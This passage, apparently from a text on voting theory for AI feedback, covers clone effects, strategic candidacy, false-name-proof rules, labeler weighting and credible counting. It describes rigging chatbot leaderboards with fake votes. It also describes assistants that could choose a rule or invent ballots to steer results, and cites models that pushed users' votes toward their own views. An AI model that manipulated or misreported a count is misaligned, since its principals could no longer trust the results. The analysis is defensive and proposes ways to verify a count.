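Standard reward models don't have this property, even when people can't tell the copies apart. Suppose the sample for the same five people and three colours contains four identical-looking blues, and people choose between them at random. If we count each option as tied with itself, each blue has a Borda score of 0.6 + 0.6 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.2, while red has 4 × 0.4 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.1. Blue beats red, although red won when there was only one blue.

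Halpern and colleagues describe a solution by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. Each response's weight is the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other candidate. If the three colours originally had equal weights, each of the four blues gets a quarter of blue's weight. Red then scores 1.9 and blue 1.7, as they did with one blue.

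This limits the effect of near-copies as well as exact ones, but someone has to decide how to measure the distance between two responses. Maximal lotteries need no such measure, and exact copies don't affect their result, but near-copies can.

A losing option can affect the result without resembling any other option. In *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) prove that under any non-dictatorial rule that always elects a unanimous favourite, a candidate who doesn't win can sometimes change the result by entering or leaving the election. In an earlier draft (1998), they also show that when a group eliminates options in successive votes, letting candidates decide whether to run makes more outcomes possible in equilibrium.

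Suppose the C voter in the first section had proposed C herself. If she leaves it on the ballot and everyone votes sincerely under plurality, A, her last choice, wins. If she withdraws it, B wins by 4 to 3. The A voters, by contrast, would gain by proposing C themselves if nobody else had.

An AI that drafts the whole list of options can add or remove any of them, as all the candidates in an election could if they decided together who would run. Letting principals add their own options guards against omissions, but it also lets them add spoilers.

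### One person, many votes

A family knows how many people are voting, but the operator of a website where anyone can rate an AI's answers often doesn't, so one person can vote under several names. A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody ever gains by casting extra votes. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof but not false-name-proof, and the median isn't false-name-proof either. If five people want 18, 19, 21, 22 and 26 degrees and the median sets the temperature, the person who wants 26 can get it by opening four more accounts and voting for 26 from each.

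In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2008) identified the rules for ranked ballots that pass the test, treat all voters and all options alike, and never make anyone worse off for voting. With some fixed probability, such a rule picks one of the options at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and picks the one every voter prefers, or tosses a coin between them if voters disagree.

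On every pair of options, at least one of the seven colleagues disagrees with the others, so all these rules pick A, B and C a third of the time each, even though six of the seven like C least.

Groups can do slightly better when the options lie along a line. One version of the thermostat in the third section stayed at 20 degrees unless everyone wanted it warmer or everyone wanted it cooler. If it then moves only as far as the ideal of the person closest to 20, extra accounts can't move the temperature further from 20.

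These rules are unresponsive because they have to work even when extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose that each extra vote costs a voter c, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to her. For two options that both receive votes, they prove that the most responsive false-name-proof rule elects the leader with probability

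½ + c × (the leader's margin in votes),

up to a maximum of 1. An extra vote then raises her chance of winning by at most c, which is no more than it costs. If c is 0.15, an option that leads by 3 to 2 wins 65% of the time, and one that leads by 6 to 2 always wins. In a large electorate the margin is usually big enough to make the majority's choice certain. If extra votes were free, the best rule would toss a coin even at 100 votes to 1.

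Coalitions can defeat this rule by sharing the cost of extra votes. Suppose the honest vote is tied at 2 to 2 and the two people on one side each cast an extra vote. Their option's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also find the best rule that resists coalitions, but it is much less responsive. If c is 0.1 and each voter favours A with a probability between one third and two thirds, the coalition-resistant rule contradicts the majority at least 40% of the time as the electorate grows.

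### Rigging a leaderboard

Public chatbot leaderboards face this problem. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site combines the votes into a ranking, often with Bradley–Terry scores. A high rank can be worth far more to a developer than an extra account costs.

Researchers studying vote rigging on these sites found that hiding the models' names offers limited protection, because voters can often tell from an answer which model wrote it. In their simulations, false votes could raise a model's ranking even when they made up a small share of the total.

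This is possible because models ranked next to each other often have very similar scores. Suppose two models have faced the same opponents, and the first has won 50% of 10,000 comparisons while the second has won 50.5%. About a hundred false wins would bring the first model level with the second. A rigger can also vote against close rivals in comparisons that don't involve the favoured model.

These studies show that rigging is feasible, and they don't measure how often it happens. Sites can make rigging harder by requiring accounts, limiting the number of votes per person and looking for unusual voting patterns. But anything that makes rigging harder also makes it harder for honest visitors to take part.

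### Whose feedback should count?

Even if everyone has only one account, somebody has to decide whom to ask. Conitzer and colleagues start with the stakeholders, meaning everyone the AI system will affect. If developers can't ask all of them, they could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. They could also let stakeholders elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Young children and others who can't easily state their preferences may need somebody to speak for them. In practice, developers have recruited labelers through crowdwork sites and contractors.

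Recruiting labelers determines how much influence each group has, even if nobody thinks of it as setting weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared a model trained on pooled labels with a randomly drawn labeler, and point out that developers set the probabilities of that draw when they decide who enters the labeling pool.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users live in cities and half in the countryside, but 80 of its 100 labelers live in cities. If each labeler supplies the same number of labels on each query, the urban labelers have 80% of the influence. If the developers pay per label and set no limit, a labeler who works three times as fast as a colleague can have three times the influence.

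The developers could balance the two groups by counting each rural label four times. Each rural labeler would then have 2.5% of the influence and each urban labeler about 0.6%. But this gives an urban labeler a reason to claim that she lives in the countryside. Strategyproof training doesn't prevent that lie, because it only removes the incentive to misreport preferences.

Equal influence isn't always the right goal. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers might give more weight to experienced evaluators, or treat people who influence one another as less than fully independent. When a yes-or-no question has a correct answer and people judge it independently, there is a standard formula for the weights. If person i is right with probability pᵢ, the best weight is proportional to

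ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

By this formula, a voter who is right 90% of the time should get more than five times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. The formula doesn't apply to differences of taste. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the weights, which they call a governance question.

### Can the principals trust the count?

With the 23 ballots at the start of this section, C wins under the Borda count, A wins under the Hare rule, and B wins under *ranked pairs*, which breaks the majority cycle in these ballots by ignoring the narrowest majority. An assistant that sees the ballots before it chooses the rule can therefore make any of the three options win and still count correctly.

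Mechanism design usually assumes that the designer announces a rule and keeps to it. In 2020 the economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li studied auctions without this assumption. They call a mechanism *credible* if the person running it does best by following the rules, even though she could break them in ways that no participant would detect alone.

Suppose two people bid 100 and 60 in a second-price auction. The winner should pay 60, but the auctioneer can tell her that the other bid was 95. She can't tell that this is false, so the auction is not credible, even though it is strategyproof. In a sealed first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so the auctioneer gains nothing by inventing another one, but bidders have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them.

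In an ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder is left. Bidders do best by staying in until the price reaches what the item is worth to them. An auctioneer who invents a rival to push the price higher risks losing the sale. Akbarpour and Li proved that, under standard assumptions, a revenue-maximising auction can be both credible and strategyproof only if it takes more than one round.

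A secret ballot makes it easier for a dishonest operator to misreport the result. If the seven colleagues vote by plurality, each knows only their own ballot, which is consistent with any winner. The median thermostat has the same problem. Under random dictatorship, the assistant can claim to have drawn somebody else's ballot. Whether these rules are strategyproof for the voters doesn't depend on the assistant's honesty, but none of them is credible if the assistant cares who wins.

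A veto is easier to check. If a group keeps its current plan unless everyone votes to change it, anybody who voted against the change will know if the assistant wrongly announces that it passed. But the assistant could still block a change by inventing a vote against it.

An assistant can also miscount without trying to cheat. The previous section described language models that acted as trustees and often moved people's votes towards the models' own views. If a language model reads everyone's wishes and writes down a decision, the principals can't tell which rule it applied, or whether it would apply the same one tomorrow. It would be safer to have the model interview people and let a short ordinary program count the ballots.

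Principals can then make the count easier to verify. Before anyone votes, the assistant can publish the list of voters, the options, the weights, the tie-break rule and the counting program. After the vote, it can publish the ballots so that each person can find her own and anyone can repeat the count. In a small group, the ballots may reveal who wants what, even without names. Cryptographic voting systems can avoid this by letting voters check that the count includes their ballots and that the total is correct, without revealing how anyone voted.

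Rules that use chance need a fair draw as well. Each of the seven colleagues could seal a number from 0 to 6 in an envelope before anyone opens one. They then add the numbers, divide by 7 and use the remainder to pick the ballot. The draw is fair if even one person chooses her number at random and keeps it secret until the envelopes are opened, as long as nobody can withdraw an envelope after seeing the others.

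A model trained on thousands of people's labels is much harder to check, because few people could afford to repeat the training. The certification methods that An and Du describe can show, in restricted settings, that a trained auction network rewards honesty, but they can't show that the operator used that network on the bids it received.

When the conditions of the random-labeler result hold, an auditor can make a partial check by comparing the model's answers with the labelers' choices. In the colours example, the auditor would expect the model to pick red in 47% of queries. If it picked red in two thirds of them, the developers might have changed the labels or pushed the model harder towards its highest scores.

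This check wouldn't catch a developer who deleted labels before giving the rest to the auditor. Conitzer and colleagues similarly warn that developers could remove inconvenient feedback under the guise of correcting labels for human biases. To detect missing labels, the auditor would need a separate record of what people submitted, such as receipts that the labelers keep.
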